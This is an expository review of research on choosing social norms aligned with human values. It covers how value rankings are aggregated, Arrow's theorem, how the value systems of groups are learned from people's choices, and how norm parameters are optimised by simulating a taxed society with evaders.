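Psychologists have drawn up general lists of human values, but many of these values are irrelevant to a given decision. Benevolence, for instance, rarely matters when people decide what to eat. Rankings also depend on context. In an example from Liscio and colleagues (2022), someone who normally puts freedom above safety may put safety first during a pandemic. A ranking from a general survey may therefore be wrong for the situation the norms will regulate.

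*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) examines a 2020 consultation on energy policy by the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participating resident divided 100 points among six options and gave written reasons. The consultation's designers then identified the five values that came up most often in those reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

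To estimate each participant's ranking, Lera-Leri and colleagues use a method that Siebert, Liscio and colleagues published in 2022. The method starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options. A value's score is the total points the participant gave to the options it is relevant to. Suppose the participant gives the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points. If cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four, it scores 100. If self-determination is relevant only to the first two, it scores 70 and ranks lower.

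The method uses a participant's written reasons to correct the table. If she supports energy storage for the sake of cooperation, which the table does not link to storage, the method adds that link and removes the one between storage and cost-effectiveness. If two values have the same score and she mentioned only one, the method ranks that one higher.

The starting table favours cost-effectiveness because it marks that value as relevant to all six options. Before any corrections, cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every participant, and no other value can score higher. It also came first in most of the combined rankings below, but some of that lead may reflect the table rather than the residents' preferences.

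### Combining many rankings into one

The same paper treats aggregation as a search for the ranking that is closest to everyone's. Let Rᵢ[j] be the position of value j in person i's ranking, and R_S[j] its position in the combined ranking. The weight wᵢ is the influence given to person i. The method chooses the positions R_S[j], which may be fractions, to minimise

U_p = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|ᵖ )^(1/p)

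The designer can set p to any number from 1 upwards. At p = 1 the method minimises total disagreement, so with equal weights each value gets its median position. At p = 2 each value gets its mean position. A larger p puts more emphasis on the people who disagree most. At p = ∞ only the largest disagreement counts, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest positions is always a solution. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

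An earlier version, by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, applies the formula to grades instead of positions. Each person grades from 0 to 1 how strongly she prefers one value to another, with 0.5 meaning indifference. Suppose four residents slightly prefer comfort to safety and grade safety over comfort at 0.4. A fifth cares only about safety and gives a grade of 1. The results are:

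| p | Combined grade | Value ranked first | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Comfort | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | Safety | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Safety | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 0.70 | Safety | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The order switches at about p = 1.9. At p = ∞ the grade depends only on the lowest and highest answers, so it would be 0.70 even if a thousand residents had answered 0.4. Residents can also gain by exaggerating: if the fifth resident's honest grade were 0.8, she could raise the result from 0.60 to 0.70 by answering 1.

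The egalitarian method protects whoever is farthest from the combined ranking, and that person may not be disadvantaged in any other way, so the name overstates what the method does. Abia and colleagues recommend a high p when a minority has a lot at stake, such as people who need ramps instead of stairs, and p = 1 when the outliers are a small group trying to sabotage the process. The designer therefore has to know who the outliers are before choosing p.

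In the Dutch case, with 795 participants of equal weight, the combined positions were:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = ∞ all five values tie, because somebody ranked each value first and somebody else ranked it fifth. The same will happen in almost any large consultation, so the egalitarian extreme usually gives the designer no ranking. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest disagreement from three positions to two, and raised the average disagreement by about 8%.

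Lera-Leri and colleagues also combine people's views on which values are relevant to which options. Only 45% of participants made the most common link, between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge. Since no link had a majority, p = 1 removes them all, while p = ∞ sets every link to 0.5, so a designer could not use either result to distinguish between norms. The mean, p = 2, sets each link to the percentage of participants who made it.

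The paper suggests choosing the value of p whose result is equally far from both extremes, which was about 3 in the Dutch case. This helps describe a choice of p but doesn't justify one. *A general approach for computing a consensus* (Salas Molina, Bistaffa and Rodriguez Aguilar) extends the method to combine several values of p, which could help when stakeholders disagree about p.

Even when p is fixed, the ranking of values may remain undetermined. When Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 34 countries from the European Values Study with equal weights, 17 put religion first and 17 put permissiveness first. Any grade from 0.48 to 0.51 is then optimal at p = 1. The paper reports 0.504, which puts religion first, but this is only one of the optimal grades.

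### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Abia and colleagues criticise the 2022 paper for not studying the formal properties of its method. The best-known limit on such methods is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options, and it shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
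- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- The order of two options in the result depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The theorem applies to value systems if there are at least three values, people submit only rankings, any ranking is possible, and the designer needs one complete ranking. These conditions usually hold in norm selection, so every method must violate at least one of the theorem's fairness criteria.

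Averaging positions violates the third condition. Suppose three residents rank safety first, comfort second and thrift third, while two rank comfort first, thrift second and safety third. The mean position is 1.6 for comfort, 1.8 for safety and 2.6 for thrift, so comfort wins. If the designer leaves thrift off the list, the means become 1.4 for safety and 1.6 for comfort, so safety wins, even though no resident has changed her mind about safety and comfort. Value identification therefore determines which values count and can also affect how they rank.

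The version with grades handles each pair of values separately, so it keeps the third condition but may not produce a ranking. Suppose three residents submit these rankings, with a grade of 1 for each value over every value below it:

- safety, comfort, thrift
- comfort, thrift, safety
- thrift, safety, comfort

Two out of three prefer safety to comfort, two prefer comfort to thrift, and two prefer thrift to safety. At p = 1 and p = 2, the combined preferences form a cycle, which no selection method can use. At p = ∞, all three values tie. The European case avoids the problem only because it has two values.

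There are ways around the theorem. If the values lie on a spectrum and everyone prefers those closer to her own favourite, majority comparisons between pairs do not form circles. Abia and colleagues also point to the economist Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework to strengths of preference that can be compared between people. If residents score each value from 0 to 10, and an 8 means the same from everyone, the designer can average the scores. But she then has to defend that assumption, which is difficult with moral values.

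### What a single ranking hides

Suppose half of a town ranks safety first, comfort second and thrift third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. All three values have an average position of 2, so they tie. They would also tie in a town where nobody cared about the order, so a designer who sees only the combined ranking can't tell the two towns apart.

People can also agree on the ranking but disagree about what the values mean. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. If they grade carrying a gun at 1 and −1 for security, the average is 0, so security ranks first but has no influence on any norm about guns. Abia and colleagues suggest leaving out values whose interpretations differ too much, or splitting them, for example into public and private security. They also suggest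 letting the people concerned deliberate, though discussion can push a group towards conformity or more extreme positions.

The combined ranking also represents only the people who took part, whatever value of p is chosen. Abia and colleagues mention that Paris's participatory budget, one of the more successful, had 137,622 participants in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. Some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier than average.

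### Learning several value systems from choices

A designer can instead keep several value systems, one for each group of like-minded people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such groups from people's choices. They tested it on 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains.

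The method assumes that everyone agrees on how well each route serves each value, and that people differ only in how much weight they give the values. Neural networks learn a score for every route on time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Each group has a set of weights for the three values, and the method repeats two steps:

1. Assign each traveller to the group whose weights best predict her choices.
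2. Adjust the weights and the route scores to fit the choices of each group's members.

The method occasionally changes the groups at random, which helps it escape poor solutions. Throughout, it gives priority to route scores that match the stated meanings of the values. It also favors groups that would make different choices from one another.

With a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. With three groups the figure was 84.5%:

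| Main value | Travellers (average of ten runs) | Weight of that value | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% |

The two most similar groups would disagree on about 43% of the choices. (The text of the paper gives 46%, but 43% is consistent with the other results.) The groups also differ in the purpose of their trips, which the algorithm didn't use, and this is some evidence that the groups are real. In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of all travellers.

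The number of groups is less certain. The algorithm always used the maximum number allowed. The paper's own index, which is higher when groups are more distinct and predictions more accurate, was highest with two groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still preferred three because two hardly improved on one.

The meaning of "comfort" is also uncertain. Nobody asked the travellers which route served which value. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two conflicted, nothing constrained how the model scored comfort. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain why a single group puts all its weight on comfort.

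Choices between trains are also weak evidence of moral values. The cost group had a below-average income, so its members may choose cheap trains because they have to. Their choices don't show that they want thrift to guide the rules for everyone.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions. Each agent compares pairs of sequences, overall and on each value separately. The algorithm also collects new comparisons as it learns, and finds how an agent with each group's values should behave.

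They tested the algorithm on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five different value systems, who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The other had 28 drivers with 14 value systems, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons held back for testing, the learned value systems matched the firefighters' preferences 96.8% of the time and the drivers' 90.8%, compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for the best competing method. The algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters, but only four to six groups of drivers, so it merged many of the drivers' value systems. The test also favoured the algorithm, because the simulated agents weighed their values exactly as the model assumes.

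### When the ranking is slightly wrong

All these methods can put two values in the wrong order. Whether that matters depends on the candidate norms. Suppose a town ranks safety first, nature second and recreation third, and has four candidate norms for its park:

- Prohibit entry at night, which promotes safety.
- Prohibit walking on the meadow, which promotes nature.
- Permit ball games on the meadow, which promotes recreation.
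- Permit picnics on the meadow, which also promotes recreation.

The ban on walking excludes both ball games and picnics. The lexicographic method that Serramia and colleagues introduced in 2020 then gives these results:

| Ranking given to the method | Selected along with the night ban |
|---|---|
| Safety, nature, recreation (correct) | Ban on walking |
| Nature, safety, recreation | Ban on walking |
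| Safety, recreation, nature | Ball games and picnics |
| Safety first, nature and recreation tied | Ball games and picnics |

With the correct ranking, the night ban has a weight of 6, the ban on walking 3, and the two permissions 1 each. The selected pair, the two bans, scores 9, against 8 for the night ban with both permissions. Swapping nature and recreation in the ranking lowers the ban on walking to 1 and raises each permission to 2, so the totals become 7 and 10.

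Swapping the top two values doesn't change the norm set, because the town can enact the norms for both, but swapping the bottom two replaces one norm with two others that conflict with it. An error near the bottom of the ranking can therefore change the norm set more than an error at the top.

Recording a slight preference as a tie has the same effect as the swap. In the Dutch case, Lera-Leri and colleagues count two values as tied if their combined positions differ by no more than 0.05. That cut-off could determine which norms a designer selects.

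The additive method may be less sensitive to errors in the ranking. If the park had a third recreation norm compatible with the other two, and only promotion counted, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would put the recreation norms ahead by 7 to 6 under the correct ranking. They would still score higher if nature and recreation swapped places in the ranking. The outcome is the same in both cases only because three norms for the lesser value already outweigh one for the greater.

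A designer can check for this problem by swapping each pair of neighbouring values and running the solver again. With five values, this takes only four extra runs. If a swap changes the selected norms, she knows which two values to ask residents about. She can then ask about the meadow itself instead of nature and recreation in the abstract.

Abia and colleagues suggest applying a similar idea to aggregation, by choosing the combined value system whose decisions differ least from those that people's own value systems would lead to. Errors that don't change any decision would then do no harm. They recommend this method when there are few possible decisions, and propose using a sample of them when there are many. Norm selection would usually need a sample, because a list of norms has so many subsets.

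## Setting the parameters of norms by simulating the society

In outcome-based methods, the designer describes a good state of the society. A program then simulates the society under many norms and looks for the ones that bring it closest to that state. The additive and lexicographic methods start instead from somebody's judgement of how norms, or the actions they regulate, affect each value.

### Values as preferences between states

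Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) lay the formal groundwork in *Value alignment*. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and define a value as a preference between states. The number Prf_v(s, s′), from −1 to 1, measures how much better s′ is than s under value v. For instance, someone who values gender equality prefers a state in which men and women earn the same. Each agent has its own preferences, so two agents can share a value and still interpret it differently.

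Norms change where actions lead. On payday, a worker's money grows by her whole salary if there is no income tax, but only by 80% of it under a 20% tax. A path is a sequence of such steps. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference gain per step, over all the paths that are possible under the norm. There are usually too many paths to list, so the designer takes a random sample of x paths, each l steps long:

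Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf_v(s, s′) / (x · l), summed over every step from s to s′ in the sample

Sierra and colleagues try this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from smaller gains. They measure inequality between the players' accumulated gains, x and y, as |x − y| / max(x, y). A step promotes equality by the amount it lowers this number.

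Suppose the first player always cooperates, and the second defects in five rounds out of ten:

| Tax | First player's total | Second player's total | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Incremental | 15 | 35 | 0.57 |

The flat tax shrinks both totals by a third, so their ratio stays the same. The incremental tax does slightly better. This agrees with the published result, which comes from 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds.

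Another published result looks wrong. For a player who always cooperates and cares only about her own relative gain, (x′ − x)/x′, the paper ranks no tax first, the flat tax second and the incremental tax last. But in each round this player gains either nothing or a fixed amount, which is 6 without tax, 4 with the flat tax and 3 with the incremental tax. This amount cancels out of the fraction, so the three norms tie if she starts with nothing.

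Measuring gains also means that a norm can keep the world in an ideal state and score zero. In a driving example from *Measuring Value Alignment*, a car under a norm of always driving slowly starts safe and stays safe, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. The slow-driving norm correctly ranks higher, but it gets the same score as a norm that has nothing to do with safety.

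### Grading the final state

Montes and Sierra grade states instead of steps. A value semantics function f_v gives each state a grade from −1, if the state strongly opposes value v, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The alignment of a norm system is the expected grade of the state in which the society ends up:

Algn(Ω, v) = E[f_v(final state)], over the paths that are possible under Ω

The two definitions rank norm systems in the same order if the preference for s′ over s is the difference in grade, f_v(s′) − f_v(s), and all paths have the same length and starting state. When we add up these differences along a path, the intermediate grades cancel, leaving the final grade minus the initial one. The rankings can differ when preferences have another form, such as the relative gain above.

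Grading only the final state ignores how the society got there. A norm system that starves people for nine rounds and feeds them in the tenth scores as well as one that feeds them throughout. Montes and Sierra mention that the designer could instead use the average or the worst grade along the path. They also replace the individual agents' preferences with the viewpoint of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority that can see everyone's wealth.

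The designer's work then has four steps:

1. Choose the variables that describe a state of the society.
2. Write parametric norms, whose form is fixed but whose numbers are still open, and set the permitted range of each number.
3. Write a value semantics function for each value.
4. Run a search for the numbers with the highest alignment.

Each norm controls a different part of a step, such as how much people pay or how the money returns to them, so the norms can't conflict, and this method uses no norm net. The simulation, rather than the designer, determines which norm supports which value. But the search can only find norms whose form the designer thought of, whereas a list of candidate norms can be collected from thousands of residents.

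### A society with taxes and tax evaders

Montes and Sierra illustrate the method with 200 agents whose initial wealth is random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. In each round the program sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. Four norms with twelve numbers between them govern what happens:

| Norm | What it sets | Permitted range |
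|---|---|---|
| n₁, collect | Share of their wealth that members of each group pay | 0–100% for each group |
| n₂, redistribute | Share of the common fund that each group receives | 0–100% for each group, 100% in total |
| n₃, catch | Chance of detecting an evader in a given round | 0–50% |
| n₄, fine | Surcharge on the tax that a detected evader owes | 0–100% |

The fund grows by 5% before the program pays it out. The members of each group, including evaders, split the group's share equally. No one pays more than they have.

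The first value is equality, which Montes and Sierra define through the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. With xᵢ for the wealth of agent i, x̄ for average wealth and |G| for the number of agents,

GI(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 · |G|² · x̄)

f_equality(s) = 1 − 2 · GI(s)

The second value is fairness, which here means that evaders should end up poor:

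f_fairness(s) = 2 · (share of evaders who are in the poorest group) − 1

Uniformly distributed wealth has a Gini index of about 1/3, so the society starts with an equality grade of about 0.33. One in five evaders starts in the poorest group, which gives a fairness grade of −0.6. Each grade is zero at the midpoint of its scale, so a Gini index of 0.5 counts as neutral, but this doesn't reflect any view about how much inequality is acceptable.

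For the search, Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and recombination. It suits this problem because alignment is an average over simulations, with no formula whose slope the program could follow. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create 100 norm systems with random numbers.
2. Simulate each one 500 times for ten rounds, and average the grades of the final states.
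3. Draw two norm systems at random and keep the better one as a parent. Do this again for a second parent, then blend the numbers of the two.
4. When there are enough offspring, replace the old population with them, but carry over the five best old systems.
5. Repeat from step 2 until some norm system scores above 0.9, until 50 generations pass without improvement, or until generation 500.

A search that ran to the end would simulate the society about 25 million times. The results were:

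| | Best for equality | Best for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, from poorest group to richest | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Redistribute, from poorest group to richest | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Catch | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, so wealth is almost equal. A fairness score of 0.93 means that on average 96.5% of the evaders finish in the poorest group.

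Montes and Sierra call these norm systems optimal, but the search stops once a score exceeds 0.9, as both scores do. The systems are therefore only the best found by that point, and better ones may exist. Many similar settings would probably have passed the threshold too, so it would be a mistake to look for a reason why the second group pays 29% and the third 26%.

The next table shows the effect of the two systems after just one round, starting from the average wealth in each group and assuming that everyone pays.

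| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| After one round, equality norms | 23 | 38 | 51 | 65 | 76 |
| After one round, fairness norms | 13 | 54 | 92 | 54 | 44 |

The equality norms move everyone towards the middle. The fairness norms make the third group the richest, move the richest group down to fourth place, and leave the poorest where they were.

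### How much each norm contributes

A designer who gets twelve numbers from a search will want to know which of the norms matter. Montes and Sierra answer this with the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the earnings of a team among its members. Here the team is the norm system and the earnings are its alignment. (The name comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and has nothing to do with moral values.) The Shapley value of norm nᵢ for value v is

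φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |Ω′|! · (|Ω| − |Ω′| − 1)! / |Ω|! ] · [ Algn(Ω′ ∪ {nᵢ}, v) − Algn(Ω′, v) ]

where the sum runs over every subset Ω′ of the norm system that leaves out nᵢ. This amounts to adding the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the alignment changes when nᵢ joins. Four norms have 24 orders and 16 subsets.

Removing a norm means resetting its parameters to a baseline, because the society must have some tax rate, even if it is zero. Montes and Sierra require the baseline to keep the society exactly in its initial state, however long the simulation runs. For the tax model they choose no taxes, an equal split of the fund, no detection and no fines. They have no general way of finding a baseline for other models.

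The published Shapley values are:

| Norm | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribute | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catch | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The Shapley values add up to the gain over the baseline, as they should. The baseline scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness, close to the 0.33 and −0.6 expected from the initial distribution. The gains are therefore 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61 for equality and 0.93 + 0.59 = 1.52 for fairness.

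They resemble the support rates of the additive method in that they add up over the norms. But they come from outcomes, and they hold only within one norm system. The same fine could be worth much more or much less alongside other tax rates.

They are also easy to misread. Redistribution gets only 0.03 for equality, and Montes and Sierra conclude that wealth becomes more equal as soon as the agents have paid their taxes, before any money returns to them. But the group averages show that most of the reduction in inequality comes from the fund's equal payments. The Gini index of these averages is 0.32 before the round, 0.31 after everyone has paid and 0.21 after the fund has paid out. The taxes leave relative wealth almost unchanged because nearly everyone pays a similar percentage, as with the flat tax in the prisoner's dilemma.

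Redistribution gets so little credit because the baseline already splits the fund equally. Its Shapley value measures only what the program gained by changing the groups' shares from 20% each to 20, 22, 19, 26 and 13%. The requirement that the baseline leave the society unchanged doesn't determine the split, because without taxes the fund is empty and any split meets it. If the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest group, redistribution would get much more of the credit and collection much less, although the norm system would be the same.

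A Shapley value near zero doesn't prove that a norm has no effect, because its helpful and harmful effects may cancel out. Montes and Sierra therefore check whether adding a norm ever lowers the alignment. It never does in the equality system but sometimes does in the fairness system. For example, collecting taxes without detecting any evaders lets them keep all their money while everybody else pays.

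### What the measures miss

Both norm systems do well on the measure that the designer wrote down and badly on what she probably meant by it.

Under the equality norms, most evaders become the richest agents, at least in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot. The rates of detection and punishment make evasion profitable. If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, an evader who owes a tax of T pays nothing 56% of the time and 1.61T the other 44%, which averages 0.71T, less than the tax itself. Ten rich agents among 200 hardly affect the Gini index, so the equality measure barely changes. The measure also doesn't depend on how much wealth there is, so a society in which everyone is equally destitute would score almost perfectly.

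Under the harshest enforcement the model permits, with a 50% chance of detection and a fine of 100%, an evader who owes tax T pays 0.5 × 2T = T on average, the same as an honest agent of equal wealth. A search for norms that make evaders poor therefore has to use something besides detection and fines.

Montes and Sierra's explanation is that high tax rates take a lot from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, and the fund passes this wealth to the middle, which consists mainly of law-abiding agents. This can't be the whole explanation, because an undetected evader pays nothing, whatever the rate. High rates hurt evaders only when they are caught. A detected evader owes 72% × 1.56 = 112% of her wealth in the fourth group and 66% × 1.56 = 103% in the richest, so she loses everything.

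Redistribution then keeps the evader poor. An evader in the richest group who loses everything gets about 13 from the fund in the first round, which puts her level with the poorest group. That group receives 2% of the fund, a tenth of an equal share, so she has almost no way to become rich again. Her chance of escaping detection for all ten rounds is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Detection, fines and redistribution have similar Shapley values, which fits this account, in which each depends on the other two.

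Agents who have always paid their taxes are caught in the same trap. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members of that group are law-abiding, even when the fairness score is perfect. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their fairness norms impoverish honest citizens. The fairness score does not reflect this because it depends only on which group the evaders are in, not on how poor that group is.

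A designer could rewrite the measure, for instance to compare the average wealth of evaders and honest agents, and search again. She could also optimise equality and fairness together. Either way, she has to inspect the simulated society herself, because norms can score highly and still fail in this way.

### Agents that never react

A simulation can only reveal consequences that its designer has built in. In the tax model, honest agents always pay and evaders always try not to, whatever the fine, so fines deter nobody. The fine's Shapley value of 0.01 reflects only the money it moves. The model also leaves out work, so taxes can't discourage it. Wealth grows only through the common fund, which adds 5% to whatever the agents pay in, so higher taxes make this society richer.

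Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, but their method doesn't depend on this omission. They also assume perfect enforcement, so no agent can break the rules of collection and redistribution except in the way the model provides for evaders. They expect the best norms to change with the make-up of the society, and describe the choice of ten evaders as arbitrary. With more than 40 evaders, the fairness measure could not reach 1, because the evaders would not all fit into the poorest group.

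Other simulations include agents that make their own decisions. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) models citizens who go about their daily affairs under a legal framework, to study how laws that discriminate against the poor affect poverty and inequality.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates how 100 workers react to taxes. Each worker is played by a language model with a personal history based on US census data, and chooses how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Another language model acts as the planner and adjusts the rates of seven tax brackets to raise social welfare, which the paper measures from the workers' utility and income. The government returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares.

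The planner did much better when it gave the workers time to adapt before changing the rates again. It reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps, and longer years brought no further gain. A designer who grades a norm before agents have adjusted to it may therefore choose the wrong one. Including these reactions makes the simulation more relevant, but it also assumes that a language model responds to taxes as a real worker would.

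### Searching over rules written in words

Language models also make it possible to search over written rules instead of numbers. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, do this for six agents on a 6 × 6 grid, all played by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents form two teams, which gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects. They can also send messages, steal and attack. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so that two agents remain after 40 turns. The score is

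S = max(0, 0.5 · productivity + 0.3 · survival − 0.2 · conflict)

where productivity is the completed share of the projects, survival is the share of agents still alive and conflict is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Two survivors out of six contribute 0.1, so the score cannot exceed 0.6.

The search resembles the genetic algorithm for taxes, except that a language model reads the current rules and their results and proposes a revision. It runs for 30 iterations with three populations of ten rule sets, which exchange their best members every five iterations. The program simulates each rule set twice. Over ten runs each, the main rule sets scored as follows:

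| Rule set | Score | Productivity | Messages and gifts, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hoard and look after yourself | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning rules are concrete and ranked by priority. The first requires an agent holding a resource its team needs to deposit it before moving or gathering more. Others direct agents to whatever the team lacks most and limit public messages to finds of two or more units. Agents instructed to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns announcing what they were about to do.

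The comparison favours the search, because only its rules went through repeated trials in the same simulation. The high productivity also doesn't fit the environment as Kumar and colleagues describe it. With one elimination every ten turns, the agents have a total of 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 actions. If each action gathers at most one unit, they cannot complete more than 60% of projects that need 300 units in total. Either agents can gather more per action than the paper specifies, or the figures contain an error. The ranking of the rule sets could still be right, since they were all tested in the same environment.

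Human-readable rules make it easier to notice when a search has fitted norms to the measure it optimizes. For example, the last of the winning rules forbids attacks except in response to an attack, and the stated reason is that avoiding conflict protects the score.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested what happens when the real society differs from the simulated one. It used the same kind of search in three environments and compared the resulting rules with no rules and with rules that the agents proposed and voted on every ten turns. The rules from the search did best on the grid and in a public goods game, but in a trading market neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

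In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the surviving agents. The search used m = 1.5, so if everyone contributes everything, each agent gets back 15 tokens for 10. It found rules that tell agents to contribute all their tokens and to pay to punish anyone who gives less. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered m without repeating the search:

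| m | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 0.75, a quarter of the money contributed is lost, yet the rules still make everyone contribute. These rules go from the best option to the worst only because the simulation used the wrong value of m.

The score for these rules hardly changes as m falls, because productivity in this game is average wealth divided by what full contribution would earn, and when everyone contributes fully, both amounts fall together. The average agent survives for 30 of the 40 rounds, so productivity is about 0.75 and the score is about 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475, whatever m is. A society that turns every 10 tokens into 7.5 scores slightly higher than one that turns them into 15.

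## Choosing one norm set for several conflicting values

Norms optimized for one value can do great harm to another. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulated society with a cap and taxes on consumption and trade. The best policy for survival kept 13% of the agents alive, with a Gini index of 0.39. The best policy for equality lowered the index to 0.16, but only 1% survived.

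A designer who cares about several values can combine them into one score before searching for a norm set. She can also look for a norm set under which no value scores badly, or collect the best available trade-offs and then choose among them.

### Multiplying the grades

An aggregation function turns a state's grades for the separate values into a single grade from −1 to 1. The search then runs exactly as it does for one value. The usual choice is a weighted sum, though Sileno and Zurek mention that other functions are possible. For their tax model, Montes and Sierra multiply the grades for equality and fairness, because they want a high score only when the norms promote both:

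F(s) = −f_equality(s) · f_fairness(s), if both grades are negative

F(s) = f_equality(s) · f_fairness(s), otherwise

The rule needs the separate case because two negative numbers have a positive product. Without it, a state with grades of −0.5 and −0.6 would score 0.30, the same as a state with grades of 0.5 and 0.6.

The rule still fails when only one grade is negative. Suppose fairness has a grade of −0.28 and equality has a grade of 0.95. Their product is −0.27. If equality falls to 0.10, the product rises to −0.03, so the society gets a higher score by becoming less equal. The tax model starts in this situation, with positive equality and negative fairness.

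When the genetic algorithm optimized the product of the equality and fairness scores, its best norm system scored 0.66, compared with 0.95 for equality alone and 0.93 for fairness alone. Part of the drop comes from multiplying, because the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is lower than either of them. A norm system that scored 0.81 on both values would also have a product of 0.66. Measured separately, the norms found for the product score 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness.

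Even 0.66 is probably a little too high, since 0.71 × 0.88 is only 0.62. The average of a product can differ from the product of the averages, but the Shapley values also imply a lower alignment. The four printed values add up to 0.83, and adding the baseline score of −0.22 gives about 0.61. A likely reason is that the algorithm kept the highest of many noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate.

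From the poorest group to the richest, the product norms collect 2, 79, 56, 65 and 59% of people's wealth and hand out 2, 28, 25, 35 and 10% of the fund. They detect evaders 31% of the time and add a fine of 77%, a lower detection rate and a higher fine than in either single-value system. Montes and Sierra suggest that the search relied on fines because fines affect only evaders and so reduce equality little. The arithmetic supports this, since in every group except the poorest a detected evader owes between 99% and 140% of her wealth. She therefore loses practically everything the first time she is caught, and her chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%.

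Honest poor people fare no better than under the fairness norms. If the groups start with average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and everyone pays, one round leaves them with 13, 51, 62, 80 and 53. The upper four groups move closer together, while the poorest group again pays and receives almost nothing. An equality score of 0.71 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.145, which a society would have if its poorest fifth had about a quarter of the average wealth and everyone else had equal amounts.

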